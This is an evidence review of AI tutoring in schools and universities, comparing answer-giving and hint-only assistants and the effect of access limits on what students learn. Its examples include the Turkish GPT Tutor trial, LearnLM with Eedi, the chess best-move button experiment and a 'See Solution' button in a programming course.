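The error analysis partly separates the effect of giving correct help from the effect of withholding answers. On problems that GPT Base always solved, knowing the solution gave GPT Tutor no advantage, and the two assistants raised practice marks by almost the same amount (about 36 and 34 out of 100). GPT Tutor's large overall lead in practice marks therefore came mainly from giving correct help. On the matching exam problems, the estimated effects were −3.5 marks for GPT Base and +2.9 for GPT Tutor. Neither figure differs reliably from zero, but the gap is in the direction one would expect if withholding answers protected students even when the assistant made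 no mistakes. GPT Tutor also had teachers' notes on common errors, which could have produced the same gap. Separating these explanations would take another group of students, using an assistant that had the solutions and notes but gave answers freely.

This matters more now than in 2023, because current models rarely get school problems like these wrong. An unrestricted assistant today would probably raise practice marks about as much as GPT Tutor did, so the contrast between 48% and 127% is out of date. Teachers would also find copying harder to detect, because copied work was often wrong in 2023 and would now usually earn full marks.

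It is less clear from the Turkish data alone whether students would still do worse on the exam if the assistant were always right. The estimated effect for problems the model always solved is −3.5 marks, about two-thirds of the overall loss, but the confidence interval runs from roughly −9 to +2. The fractions experiments by Liu and colleagues provide better evidence, because people did worse after losing an assistant that already had every solution. Accuracy removes the risk of learning a wrong method, but it doesn't help a student who doesn't read the solution, and it takes away one of the few practical reasons to check it.

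### No harm, but no gain

Students using GPT Tutor did more than twice as well as the control group in practice, but no better in the exam. The confidence interval for the exam runs from about 9% worse to 7% better, so a small benefit is possible but a large one is unlikely. These results give schools a reason to prefer GPT Tutor to GPT Base, but little reason to buy laptops so that students can use it.

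The most likely explanation is that the practice marks overstated how much students had done for themselves. A hint that contains the next step makes a problem easier, and students who are told immediately that an answer is wrong don't need to check it themselves. The control students, who scored 28 out of 100 when practising with a textbook, had to decide for themselves where to start on each problem, as they did later in the exam. The assistant's explanations may also have added little because the sessions revised topics the class had already covered, and a teacher had just worked through examples.

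Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, rejects the conclusion that a well-designed assistant can't help. In *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* (Dolan, 2026), he says the team "tested one tool with fairly simple prompt engineering". They also tested it in only one subject at one school. The exam came right after practice, so an assistant's effect on what students remember a month later could be better or worse.

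### When guided assistants do produce a gain

Several later trials have reported gains from assistants designed to teach. The trials differ considerably in what the comparison group had, which explains much of the disagreement over whether guided assistants work.

*New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) describes OpenAI's test of ChatGPT's study mode, whose system prompt calls for partial help, guided practice and checks of understanding instead of quick answers. More than 300 college students prepared for exams in neuroscience and microeconomics. One group used ordinary online resources such as Google Search and YouTube, with Google's AI summaries switched off. Two other groups were offered slightly different versions of study mode. Sessions lasted about 40 minutes, and the analysis counted everyone offered study mode, however much they used it.

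Students offered study mode scored about 15% higher than the control group in microeconomics. They also scored higher in neuroscience, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. OpenAI notes that technical problems reduced some students' study time, and it describes the results as early. They need replication because they come from a company's preliminary test of its own product, though the mixed result suggests that OpenAI didn't report only favorable findings.

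The bigger limitation is that no group had ordinary ChatGPT, so the gain in microeconomics could come from study mode's questions and hints, or simply from having a chatbot instead of a search engine. The second explanation is plausible because when Contractor and Reyes let Middlebury students use ordinary ChatGPT for a similar length of time, the students' first test scores were about 13% higher than the control group's. The tests and students were different, so the similarity to the 15% gain with study mode may be a coincidence. Even so, OpenAI's result is weak evidence that guidance in particular helps.

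An earlier experiment, *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (Pardos and Bhandari, 2024), included an even less demanding comparison, with people who had no help at all. It tested written help with mathematics problems on 274 people. Those who had help written by ChatGPT showed a learning gain of 17%, against 1.85% for those who had no help. The gain from ChatGPT's help was not reliably different from the gain from help written by human tutors. The help appears to have consisted of worked solutions, so people learned from answers they could have copied, as the assistance dilemma allows.

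At Harvard, Kestin and colleagues compared a specially designed AI physics tutor with a class taught by active learning, in which students work on problems and discuss them during the lesson. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues, 2026) cites it as a trial in which the AI tutor came out ahead. Active learning is a much tougher comparison than no help at all. But the trial tested whether a tutor can replace a lesson, not whether an assistant should give hints or answers during homework. Withholding answers was also only one part of the tutor's design, so the trial doesn't show that it produced the result.

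### Hints with a human tutor in charge

The trial that examined the hints most closely took place in five British secondary schools in May and June 2025. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM Team and the mathematics platform Eedi, reports on 165 pupils aged 13 to 15. LearnLM is a version of Google's Gemini model with extra training for teaching. It was prompted to give short Socratic replies, meaning guiding questions instead of explanations or answers.

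Eedi sets short units of multiple-choice questions, and a pupil who gets the first question wrong receives help before trying it again. 91 of the pupils were randomly assigned to get a pre-written hint about the misunderstanding behind their wrong answer, and the other 74 to get a live chat. Each time a pupil in the chat group needed help, the platform chose at random between a human tutor and LearnLM. A human tutor approved, edited or replaced every message LearnLM drafted. Pupils couldn't see whether they had the human tutor or LearnLM.

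| Pupils who got right | Written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM, supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same question on the second try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Any later question in the unit, including the second try | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| The first question of the next unit | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The first two rows are weak evidence of learning, because pupils were returning to something they had just discussed. The last row is closer to unassisted performance, because pupils answered a question on a new topic before getting any help with it. Supervised LearnLM beat written hints on that measure by 10 percentage points, and the researchers put the probability that this advantage is real above 99.9%. Its 5.5-point lead over human tutors is much less certain (95% interval −1.4 to +12.4). Each new unit built on the previous one and usually followed soon after, so the trial can't show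 how long any advantage lasted.

The trial found a real gain from guided help. Written hints are also partial help, so the comparison with them suggests that it mattered that the help could respond to what the pupil wrote. Pupils in this trial had also all tried the question and got it wrong before getting help, whereas GPT Base students could ask for the answer before reading the problem. As with study mode, though, no group had an assistant that gave answers.

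LearnLM also shared the tutoring with human tutors, who reviewed its drafts and sent 76.4% of them with at most one or two characters changed, often an emoji. The tutors found only five factual errors in 3,617 drafts, though the platform had told the model which misunderstanding lay behind each wrong answer. The most common reason for edits (44%) was the pace of the conversation, because LearnLM kept asking questions after pupils had understood or lost patience. One tutor described it asking a child who wanted to know "Can I go now?" to dig deeper into a correct answer.

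By that count, about one draft in nine needed a person to judge that the questioning had gone on long enough. The trial doesn't show what would have happened to those pupils without that judgement.

### What happens when a student stays stuck

Ahtisham and colleagues studied a guided tutor that had no human supervisor. It ran on GPT-4o and helped students in an American university chemistry course plan solutions to eight problems. Its prompt contained instructions never to solve the problem, to ask one question at a time, and to give "increasingly specific, targeted hints" after a wrong or incomplete answer. The prompt also contained four scripted questions for each problem, with the correct answers.

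In 1,260 sessions, the researchers counted 6,630 messages in which a student was stuck. These were wrong or vague answers, requests for help, and answers hedged with words like "maybe". The last category may include students who weren't stuck, since a hedged answer can be right. The researchers counted a student as recovered if the student's next message was a completely correct answer.

To see how much the prompt matters, the researchers first had GPT 5.6 reply to 150 of these stuck messages under two simpler prompts. One told it only to act as a tutor, and the other also told it to guide the student instead of giving the answer. They compared these replies with the chemistry tutor's actual replies.

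| Replies that contained | Plain tutor prompt | "Don't give the answer" added | Detailed protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| A direct answer | 50.7% | 0% | 19.3% |
| A partial answer or hint | 43.3% | 0% | 39.3% |
| A follow-up question | 62.7% | 100% | 35.3% |
| A response to the student's error | 37.3% | 33.3% | 16.0% |

One student, working on a problem about a sample containing two isotopes of cobalt with atomic masses of about 58.93 and 59.93, wrongly suggested that the sample's average mass was greater than both. With the plain prompt, the model marked the step as wrong and worked through the calculation to the final answer. When instructed not to give the answer, it asked the student to test the idea and posed two questions about the fractions of each isotope, without identifying the error. The chemistry tutor explained that the mass was a weighted average and so fell between the two values,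 then asked how the student could use this to find the percentages.

Adding one instruction turned a model that often gave the full answer into one that only asked questions. GPT 5.6 wrote both sets of replies, so the difference must come from the prompt. The chemistry tutor is harder to compare because it ran on an older model. Its replies were the most varied of the three sets, but they addressed students' errors least often.

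That could be a problem because, in the real sessions, students recovered after 39.7% of first stuck messages but only 26.2% of third ones and 18.8% of those from the sixth onwards. Students who asked for help had the highest recovery rate after the first stuck message (47.0%) and the lowest from the sixth onwards (12.5%).

The types of reply associated with recovery also changed as students sent more stuck messages. At the first stuck message, the predicted recovery rate was 51% for replies that included a scripted question and 31% for replies without one. By the fourth, this advantage had shrunk from 20 percentage points to 3, while the advantage of addressing the student's error had grown from 5 points to 12. After a scripted question had failed, students recovered 39.8% of the time when the tutor addressed their error, compared with 28.1% when it asked another scripted question.

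The tutor rarely made that switch. After a scripted question failed, the main move in its next reply was another scripted question in 299 cases, a follow-up question in 259 and a response to the error in only 88. Part of this imbalance is unavoidable, because a student who writes "I don't understand" hasn't made an error to address. But the model often kept asking questions even though its prompt called for more specific help after each failure.

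In 252 sessions, a fifth of the total, the student apparently lost patience and left after fewer than ten messages, without starting to carry out a solution. These sessions tended to keep returning to which chemical concepts were relevant. After these students had moved on to planning a strategy, 60% of the next exchanges went back to concepts, compared with 18% for students who got as far as working out the solution.

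These findings are observational, so they can't establish that addressing errors sooner would help. Students still stuck at the fourth message probably have harder problems or weaker preparation than those stuck at the first. Recovery is also a narrow measure. If the tutor moved on to an easier scripted question and the student answered it, that may have counted as recovery even though the original difficulty remained. Ahtisham and colleagues recommend moving from questions to feedback on the error and then to a worked part of the solution, and they call for randomised trials of this policy.

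The recommendation is still sensible. Good human tutors work this way, and the tutors who supervised LearnLM did something similar when they cut its questioning short. GPT Tutor's prompt also included an instruction to give more help when a student kept struggling, although nobody has shown how closely GPT-4 followed it. When writing such a prompt, telling the assistant to withhold the answer is easier than specifying what it should do after its second hint fails.

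### Estonia's national trial

Estonia is testing a guided assistant on a much larger scale through its national AI Leap programme. Researchers at the University of Tartu worked with OpenAI to make the school version of ChatGPT question students instead of simply answering them, according to GovInsider's *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools*, which cites the New York Times. In March 2026, OpenAI described a study, run by Tartu with Stanford researchers, of nearly 20,000 students aged 16 to 18 over several months.

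The trial is randomised and, according to Apolitical's *AI Leap*, combines standardised tests with students' chat logs and tracks changes in motivation and persistence. The earlier Turkish experiment had messages and exam marks but lasted only four sessions, while the Chinese school records covered a much longer period but contained no chats. With chat logs and test scores over a longer period, researchers could see whether students who stop asking for answers in the first month are still asking better questions in the fifth, and whether their test scores also improve.

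The trial can isolate the effect of making the assistant ask questions only if the comparison group uses an ordinary chatbot. If the comparison students have no assistant, a gain would show that the whole package helps, as in the study mode trial. Eurydice's *AI Leap Initiative* reported on 13 November 2026 that the programme is expanding across general and vocational education in the 2026/27 school year. The expansion shows that the government wants to continue the programme, but it could have many reasons for that besides test scores.

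## Limits on when and how much help students get

Teachers and developers can limit when students can ask an assistant for replies, how many they get or how easily they can copy them, without changing the replies themselves as a guardrail does. Under such a rule, a student solving 3(x − 4) = 2x + 5 could get x = 17 with the full working, but only after typing in an attempt, or only for three problems an evening. One advantage over hint-only prompting is that a beginner who is completely stuck can still reach a worked solution.

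### Chess players with a button for the best move

*Self-Regulated AI Use Hinders Long-Term Learning* (Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani, 2025) describes a 12-week experiment with chess players, which suggests that it matters a great deal whether learners can get answers whenever they want. According to *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)* (Glessmer, 2026), the 216 participants belonged to chess clubs and had trained for at least a year. About half were 18 or younger. Their coaches reminded them to practise, and they earned $10 plus bonuses of up to $150.

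The players trained at home against a chess program set to their level. In some positions, every player got an alert that there was a best move to find, without being shown the move. After they moved, the platform either confirmed that they had found it or showed them the move they had missed, with an explanation. The researchers also gave some players, chosen at random, a button that revealed the best move at any time, along with the idea behind it and a suggested continuation. The project's website, *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, shows both versions.

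Players who had only the alerts improved by 64% over the 12 weeks, while those who also had the button improved by 30%. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school magazine, reports that the gap remained in a test some weeks after training ended.

Players also used the button more over time. According to Poulidis's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* in INSEAD Knowledge, they pressed it about five times a game in the first week and 11 times a game, or once every three or four moves, in the last. At first, the button helped them play better training games than the other group, but the other group eventually caught up without it.

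In interviews, the players said that overusing the button would hurt their learning. One said, "Using the option won't win me games against ..." Many also said the button made training less rewarding, and the button group played 24% fewer training games. When the researchers asked which kind of training they would choose in future, the most common choice in this group, at 40%, was training with no tips.

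Less practice probably explains only part of the loss. If improvement were proportional to the number of games played, playing 24% fewer games would have reduced the gain from 64% to about 49%, but it fell to 30%. Poulidis writes that the harm came from requests in positions that were difficult but manageable for that player. Requests in trivial or hopelessly hard positions made little difference. This roughly fits the Bjorks' idea of desirable difficulties, but this evidence is weaker than the comparison between the groups because players chose when to press the button.

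Strong players overused the button as much as beginners did. Motivated players lost less than others but still did worse than they would have without the button. Motivation was measured by how many hours a week players had spent on chess before the experiment. Knowledge at Wharton describes the motivated players as learning chess because they enjoyed it, but an ambitious parent could also have increased those hours.

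The groups differed in more than who controlled the timing. Players with the button could see the best move before choosing their own, while players without it saw the best move only after choosing, so they were in effect training under an attempt-first rule. The experiment therefore tested the addition of on-demand answers to a system of alerts. Testing timing alone would have required a third group that saw best moves in advance at moments the platform chose.

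### How far chess resembles homework

Like students doing homework, the chess players in this experiment practised alone, could get a correct answer in a second and later had to perform without it. But they had fewer reasons than students to take the answer. They had joined a club to get better at chess, and they had no assignment due the next morning and no teacher marking their games, although the platform did rank them on a leaderboard. If they couldn't resist pressing the button, students with a deadline and less interest in the subject may well find it harder.

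But the 64% and 30% are poor predictions of what would happen with homework. A chess game takes dozens of decisions, and even in the last week, players with the button made most of them without pressing it, on average. A student can give a chatbot an entire worksheet in one request. Students can also ask a chatbot questions that the button did not allow, such as why a step failed, which gives them more ways to use help well.

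Knowledge at Wharton recommends making learners wait 30 seconds for a hint or capping the number of requests in a session. The chess experiment tested neither rule, but other researchers have tested similar ones.

### Requiring an attempt before help

There is some direct support in mathematics for making students try first. *Math Education with Large Language Models* (Kumar, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023) studied how AI explanations affect learning, using an experiment with 1,200 participants. According to a summary in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026), the explanations improved later test scores most when people had attempted the practice problems before seeing the explanations.

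*Hint-Writing with Deferred AI Assistance* (2026), a much smaller study, found a difference in the same direction. Data science students wrote hints about an incorrect solution. Some saw ChatGPT's hint immediately, and others saw it only after writing their own, which they then revised. The 15 students who wrote first averaged 5.67 on the final test, and the 20 who saw the hint immediately averaged 4.75. With groups this small, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance, and the students who wrote first also spent longer on the exercise.

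In *Who Thinks First?*, Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effect of making an attempt from the effect of waiting. They paid 398 adults, nearly all of them graduates, to write a short essay on the four-day working week. One group could have a chatbot write text from the start. A second group began with a guiding version of the chatbot and unlocked the text-writing version once their draft contained a position and a supporting argument. A third group also began with the guiding version, but each person got the text-writing version at the time someone in the second group had unlocked it, regardless of what they had written themselves. A fourth group had no AI. Everyone then judged eight AI-written passages about the essay's sources without help. Half of the passages contained errors.

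| | Free access | Unlocked by own draft | Unlocked by timer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages sent | 3.4 | 7.7 | 5.4 |
| Share of essay copied from the chatbot | 47% | 27% | 25% |
| Minutes spent writing | 23.3 | 28.0 | 27.6 |
| Errors found and correctly classified, without AI | 38% | 44% | 45% |
| Minutes spent judging passages | 22.2 | 17.4 | 20.3 |

Both kinds of lock reduced copying by almost half. The timer worked as well as the requirement to write something, even though 16 of the 60 people whose timer unlocked the text-writing version still had an empty page at that point. Both groups started with a guiding assistant, which stayed on screen until they chose to switch, and fewer than half of those who unlocked the text-writing version ever used it. The default setting may therefore have mattered more than the lock.

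Around four in five messages from the draft group went to the guiding version, which invites replies by asking questions. The group's higher message count therefore didn't mean more answer-seeking.

The effect on unassisted performance is less clear. The groups did not differ reliably in how accurately they judged the passages, but the draft group was faster. Su and colleagues suggest this was because people who had to think before getting text understood the sources better. However, people who wrote the whole essay without AI took 21.0 minutes, almost as long as those with free access, which does not fit that explanation well. The comparison with the timer group is also weak, because the researchers recruited that group later and a software fault prevented the unlock for 14 of its 94 members.

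People in the draft group reported more effort than those with free access (5.2 versus 4.5 on a seven-point scale), but no more frustration or disruption. They were in a single paid session and could not paste in text from another chatbot, so this doesn't show whether they would keep using such a tool.

Students may put up with having to write something before they get help, without liking it. *Reflection-Satisfaction Tradeoff* (2025) describes a trial in which programming students were prompted to reflect either before or after an AI hint. Both groups requested slightly fewer hints than students who got no prompt, though the difference could be due to chance. Students who reflected beforehand wrote more thoughtful comments but were less satisfied with the hints. Those prompted afterwards often skipped the reflection or typed something like "helpful".

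### Making students wait

A waiting time is easier to build than a check on students' work, but it did not help in the most direct test. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) gave 334 university students in Berlin 25 minutes to study part of an economics textbook for a test that paid for correct answers. One group had an AI tutor throughout, a second got it only after ten minutes, and a third had only the text. No students could use the tutor or the text during the test.

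Students who had the tutor throughout scored 0.34 SD higher than those with only the text. Students whose access to the tutor was delayed scored 0.13 SD higher than the text-only group, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers had predicted that the delay would help, but there is no sign that it did. It may not have done any harm either, since the 0.21 SD difference between the two tutor groups fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.066).

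Students with free access had little need for the rule, since on average they read for 5.7 minutes before asking anything and used the tutor more as time went on. The delayed group sent a burst of messages as soon as the tutor appeared and sent about as many in total (7.0 against 6.1). Fischer and colleagues think that students benefit from clearing up confusion when it arises instead of saving up their questions. A simpler possibility is that the delayed group had ten fewer minutes with a useful tool. The delayed group enjoyed preparing for the test about as much as those with free access did.

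These students had no exercises to hand in, so they had little to copy. The experiment therefore can't show whether a delay reduces answer-seeking. But it raises the possibility that a delay hinders students who would have used the assistant sensibly anyway.

Any such drawback probably depends on how much time students have. Zhi and colleagues gave 393 adults seven documents about contaminated water in a town and asked them to write a reasoned decision on a company's proposal. Participants had 10 or 30 minutes, and could use a chatbot in the first third of that time, throughout, in the last third or not at all. Essays earned points mainly for valid arguments and references to the documents. Afterwards, participants summarised the documents from memory.

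| Chatbot available | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes | Documents recalled, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 | 2.23 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 2.03 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 | 2.56 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 | 2.99 |

People who had to wait for the chatbot wrote much worse essays than those who started with it when they had ten minutes, but better essays when they had 30. This reversal is statistically reliable, although the pairwise differences among the 30-minute essays are not. Recall is the only measure in the table taken without the chatbot's help. People who had the chatbot throughout remembered less than people who never had it, and those who got it late fell in between, without differing reliably from either group.

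Delays are an awkward way to discourage copying. Students say they copy mostly when a deadline is close, which is also when waiting most harms the work they hand in.

The Berlin students learned more with constant access, while the people writing about contaminated water remembered less. The likeliest reason is that their tasks differed. The Berlin students had to understand the text because they were preparing for a paid test, whereas the others had to write an essay and could get its arguments from the chatbot without reading the documents closely.

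A pause may also work after the answer has appeared. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), people who had high trust in an AI's advice had to wait ten seconds after seeing it before making their final decision. They followed bad advice less often and made better decisions. The study did not measure learning, but a similar pause could give students time to check a reply before using it.

### Quotas and prices

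Some teaching tools already limit students' access to help. The programming course in *Plan More, Debug Less* (2025) limited students to five AI hints per question to prevent over-reliance. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a tutor that made students wait ten seconds after every five questions so that access was shared fairly. Both rules applied to everyone using the tool, so the amount of help students requested can't show how the limits affected their requests or learning.

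Charging for each request works like a soft quota. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026), 124 American graduates solved puzzles by putting six objects in order using five clues. They earned 15 cents for each solved puzzle. During a 20-minute practice phase, two groups could pay to reveal the position of a random object, at 1.5 cents per request for one group and 2.7 cents for the other. A third group had no help.

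People made 6.67 requests on average at the lower price and 3.33 at the higher one. The difference is large but uncertain because individuals varied so much. When everyone then worked without help, all three groups were equally accurate, but the group that had had cheap help took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 87 for the group that had had expensive help and 92 for the group that had had none. The extra cent or so therefore seems to have prevented the slowdown.

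Wu and colleagues also found that people improved more if they spent longer working alone before asking for help. Once the researchers accounted for this, the number of requests no longer predicted improvement. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that capping the number of requests may limit the wrong thing, since a student can use all five permitted hints in the first minute. The experiment did not test whether people would keep using a tool that charged them. About 40% of those who could buy help never did, even at these prices. A school that deducted marks instead of charging cents would also penalise the beginners who most need to ask.

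### Switching off copy and paste

Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting (2024), in *AI Meets the Classroom*, discovered the effect of copy and paste by accident. They were testing whether ChatGPT helps German university students learn to program in Python when they noticed that the laboratory's computers blocked copying and pasting. Three weeks later, they repeated the experiment with both enabled. Each time, students had 45 minutes to work through 24 short lessons with exercises, then took a 20-question test without ChatGPT. A control group never had ChatGPT.

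Students sent the assistant an average of 4.45 messages when copy and paste was blocked and 7.71 when it was enabled. Nearly all of the increase came from requests for solutions, which rose from about 1.9 per student to about 5.0, while requests for explanations stayed at about 1.4. A little extra typing had evidently discouraged the solution requests that worry teachers without reducing the more useful requests for explanations. When students could paste, they sent 42% of their solution requests without having tried the exercise.

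Students with the assistant completed 18.0 exercises when they could paste and 16.3 when they could not, but scored about the same on the test (8.8 and 9.0). After the researchers adjusted for prior knowledge, students with the assistant did not score reliably better or worse than the control group in either experiment.

Lehmann and colleagues go further and conclude that pasting weakened understanding, because students who could paste got 1.4 fewer test questions right than others who completed the same number of exercises. This comparison is less informative than it sounds, because a student who solved 16 exercises and one who pasted several of the 16 count as having made equal progress. The second student would be expected to know less even if pasting took nothing away from what either had learned.

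Students who could paste and those who could not took part in different weeks, so they were not randomly assigned. But they came from the same pool, and the two control groups performed similarly, so differences between the students are unlikely to explain such a large rise in requests for solutions. Six students never used the assistant when pasting was blocked, compared with two when it was enabled, which is weak evidence that the block discouraged some students from using it. The researchers did not follow anyone beyond the session.

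ChatGPT outages provided a rougher test of limited access. In two Dutch programming courses with 113 students, Lehmann and colleagues measured how closely students' homework resembled ChatGPT's solutions and used the outages to estimate the effect of relying on it. Students whose earlier answers looked more like ChatGPT's got lower marks on later questions. A negative effect is plausible, but the estimate is implausibly large. Taken literally, each answer identical to ChatGPT's lowered later marks by 6 points out of 100, so ten would lower them by 60 points, in courses where the average homework mark was 95. Students also had ChatGPT for most of the later questions, so those marks don't measure unassisted performance.

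Blocking copy and paste would probably achieve less today, because a student at home can photograph a worksheet and send the picture to an assistant. In 2024, the students in the laboratory had to retype each exercise by hand.

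## What students do when the assistant withholds the answer

Hints can help only the students who respond to them. Suppose a student working on 3(x − 4) = 2x + 5 asks an assistant for x, and the assistant asks how to get rid of the 2x on the right. The student can answer the question, ignore it and bring up something else, ask for x again, try another chatbot, or give up. Researchers have counted all of these responses, but in different courses and with different assistants, so the rates can't be combined into a single breakdown.

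Most of the chemistry students in the study by Ahtisham and colleagues kept trying. When they were stuck, about 65% of their messages contained an attempted answer (wrong, vague or hedged), and 35% asked for help. In half of the sessions, students got as far as working out or checking a solution. In another 30%, they sent more than ten messages without getting that far, and in the remaining 20%, they left early. Some students who stopped short may still have got what they needed, because the tutor was meant to help them plan a solution, which they could then carry out on paper.

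In *Tutor, Not Solver*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) analysed a much smaller set of chats, 31 conversations with a university Python course's assistant before it had guardrails. Only 7.0% of the students' messages asked directly for an answer, while 13.4% tested what the assistant would do. The researchers saw no student use a hint, but the assistant had no instructions to offer any.

### Hints offered and hints taken up

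Neagu, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors*, compared how much partial help assistants offered with how much of it students took up. They used the language model GPT-5-mini to score each exchange in more than 9,000 chats from nine collections. The scaffolding score, from 1 to 5, is high if the assistant asks guiding questions and gives small hints without revealing the answer. The uptake score, from −1 to +1, is high if the student answers the assistant's question or tries the step it suggested, and low if the student steers the chat elsewhere.

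| Chats | Scaffolding (1 to 5) | Uptake (−1 to +1) |
|---|---|---|
| Four collections for testing AI tutors | 3.0 to 4.0 | 0.59 to 0.80 |
| CoMTA: Khan Academy's maths tutor | 4.05 | 0.68 |
| RECIPE4U: English writing, South Korea | 2.43 | 0.36 |
| StemChat: science and engineering self-study | 2.86 | 0.30 |
| StudyChat: unrestricted assistant, AI course | 1.67 | −0.02 |
| MathsChat: finds course materials | 1.41 | −0.07 |

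Developers use collections like the four in the top row to judge whether a model tutors well. In three of them, a language model played some or all of the students, and it went along with the tutor far more readily than most real students do. A model that does well when tested on such a collection may therefore do much worse in a course.

Neagu and colleagues conclude that real students frequently bypass hints. That is fair as a comparison with the test collections, but average uptake was positive for all three assistants designed to give hints, so students followed those assistants more than they led them. The near-zero scores for StudyChat and MathsChat aren't signs of resistance either, because those assistants offered few hints. However, the data tend to understate bypassing. The researchers left out chats with only one exchange, so they missed anyone who quit at the first guiding question,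 and the Khan Academy chats were selected to show effective use.

In the real courses, chats with more scaffolding also had somewhat more uptake, with correlations of 0.35 for the hint-giving assistants and 0.31 for the others. This doesn't fit well with the idea that students resist more as an assistant offers more guidance, and Kobler and colleagues likewise found about equal resistance on restricted and unrestricted assistants. The correlations don't prove that hints increase uptake, though, since it may be easier for an assistant to keep giving hints to a student who answers them.

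One of two reasons Neagu and colleagues give for why students ignore hints is that doing so has no social consequences. A student who ignores a human tutor's question may seem rude or incapable, but nobody is watching when the student ignores a chatbot, and the chatbot has no authority to insist. One of the test collections, which records real pupils with human tutors, provides weak support for this, with an uptake of 0.76. However, those tutors also opened the conversation and chose its topic, whereas students did both in the chatbot courses.

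The other reason is that the hint may not suit what the student is trying to do. Students differ in whether they want to master the material or finish quickly, what they already know, how much is at stake and how long they have been stuck. A guiding question that helps someone who got stuck a minute ago may only annoy someone who has spent hours on the problem. This explanation is plausible and fits what students say about deadlines, but the researchers had only the chats, so they could not check it against students' goals.

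They also argue that bypassing a hint isn't always bad for learning. If the assistant asks how to clear the 2x and the student instead asks why the 3 multiplies both terms in the bracket, the student may have asked the better question. The uptake score would probably be low both for this student and for one who wrote "just tell me x", so it is a poor measure of answer-seeking. The score is also somewhat rough, since two people who checked 282 chats agreed with about 79% of the model's scores.

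### A button that switched the restrictions off

Kapoor, Denny and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Student Behaviors and Motivations when using AI Teaching Assistants*, let students bypass the guardrail and counted how many did. In late 2024, 885 students in an introductory programming course at an Australasian university worked on three short problems in C. They had to write a function that tests whether a number is prime, repair one that looks for repeated values in a list, and repair one that adds up the numbers around a cell in a grid.

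A chatbot explained errors and concepts but had instructions not to write code. Once students had started a chat, they could press a "See Solution" button, which generated a full solution with an explanation. Their teachers told them they were welcome to use the button and would not lose marks for doing so.

Half of the students (440) pressed the button for at least one problem: 18% for one, 18% for two and 14% for all three. About as many pressed it for the prime-number problem (39%) as for the grid problem (38%), but far fewer did for the repeated-values problem (17%), which required only a small change to one line. One student used it only for the grid problem because they had understood the other two, which suggests that at least some students decided when to use it based on difficulty.

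The lab's instructions probably raised the figure for prime numbers. They told students to begin by asking the chatbot to write the function, which the chatbot refused to do. The researchers had also kept the problem descriptions from the chatbot so that students would practise explaining what they needed, and this made its hints less useful. On the other hand, students knew they would have to write about whether they had used the button, and some regarded it as cheating even though it was allowed. The 50% could therefore be too high or too low for an ordinary course.

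About 50% of students who started the lab on the last day pressed the button, the same as among those who started several days earlier. Only the earliest starters used it noticeably less, at 35%, and the overall differences between starting days could be due to chance. Many students still named time pressure as a reason for pressing it. This is consistent with the figures, since starting day is a crude measure of pressure. Students also differ in how much free time they have that day and what other work is due.

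The researchers didn't measure how hard students had tried before they pressed the button. On at least one problem, 37 of the 440 students first pressed it after they had already solved the problem, and some said they were curious or wanted to compare solutions. The other 403 always pressed it before they had a solution that passed all the tests, but this group includes both students who had run out of ideas and students who had barely begun.

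In written answers, students most often said they used the button because they were stuck or wanted to check their work. One had first asked the chatbot five or six questions. Others blamed themselves, including one who "honestly just got lazy" and another who asked the teachers not to "give us the option to be lazy". Most of those who never pressed it said they would learn more by solving the problems themselves, while others said the chatbot's hints were enough. A single researcher sorted the 839 answers into themes, and the paper doesn't give a count for each reason.

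Students who used the button for all three problems averaged 66 in the course's supervised exams, compared with 72 or 73 for everyone else. The button is unlikely to have caused this difference, since it was available for only one part of one weekly lab, worth 0.1% of the course mark. Students who were already struggling probably needed more solutions. Those who used the button once or twice did as well in the exams as those who never used it.

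### Socratic or direct replies

Some of the same researchers then ran a randomised trial to test whether the style of a restricted assistant affects how students respond to it (Eastwood, Denny and colleagues, 2026, *Guardrails or Roadblocks?*). The trial took place in an introductory Python course at a large American university in autumn 2025. Students solved much the same three problems as in the Australasian lab, but they worked at home, had a week to finish, and received a small amount of extra credit.

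All four versions of the assistant ran on GPT-4o and withheld complete solutions. Two gave short, direct explanations, and two replied only with guiding questions. In each pair, one version had access to the problem and the student's current code, while the other had only the chat. The trial therefore compares types of guardrail and doesn't test the effect of having one.

| | Direct, sees code | Direct, chat only | Socratic, sees code | Socratic, chat only |
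|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 37 | 32 | 30 | 33 |
| "Helped me complete the tasks" (1 to 5) | 4.27 | 4.16 | 3.53 | 4.12 |
| Messages per problem | 4.1 | 4.7 | 5.1 | 11.1 |
| Characters per message | 81 | 126 | 54 | 69 |
| Fully explained the bug afterwards | 67% | 61% | 48% | 50% |

The helpfulness rating (p = 0.007), the number of messages (p = 0.004) and their length (p < 0.001) differed to a statistically significant degree. Students' ratings of how stressful the assistant was, how correct it was and how well it helped them understand the problems did not differ reliably.

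Students needed the most messages when the assistant asked questions but could not see their work. But they gave the lowest rating to the Socratic assistant that could see their code. Perhaps students find a question more irritating when the assistant can evidently see the faulty line than when it needs the information. Eastwood and colleagues did not test this explanation.

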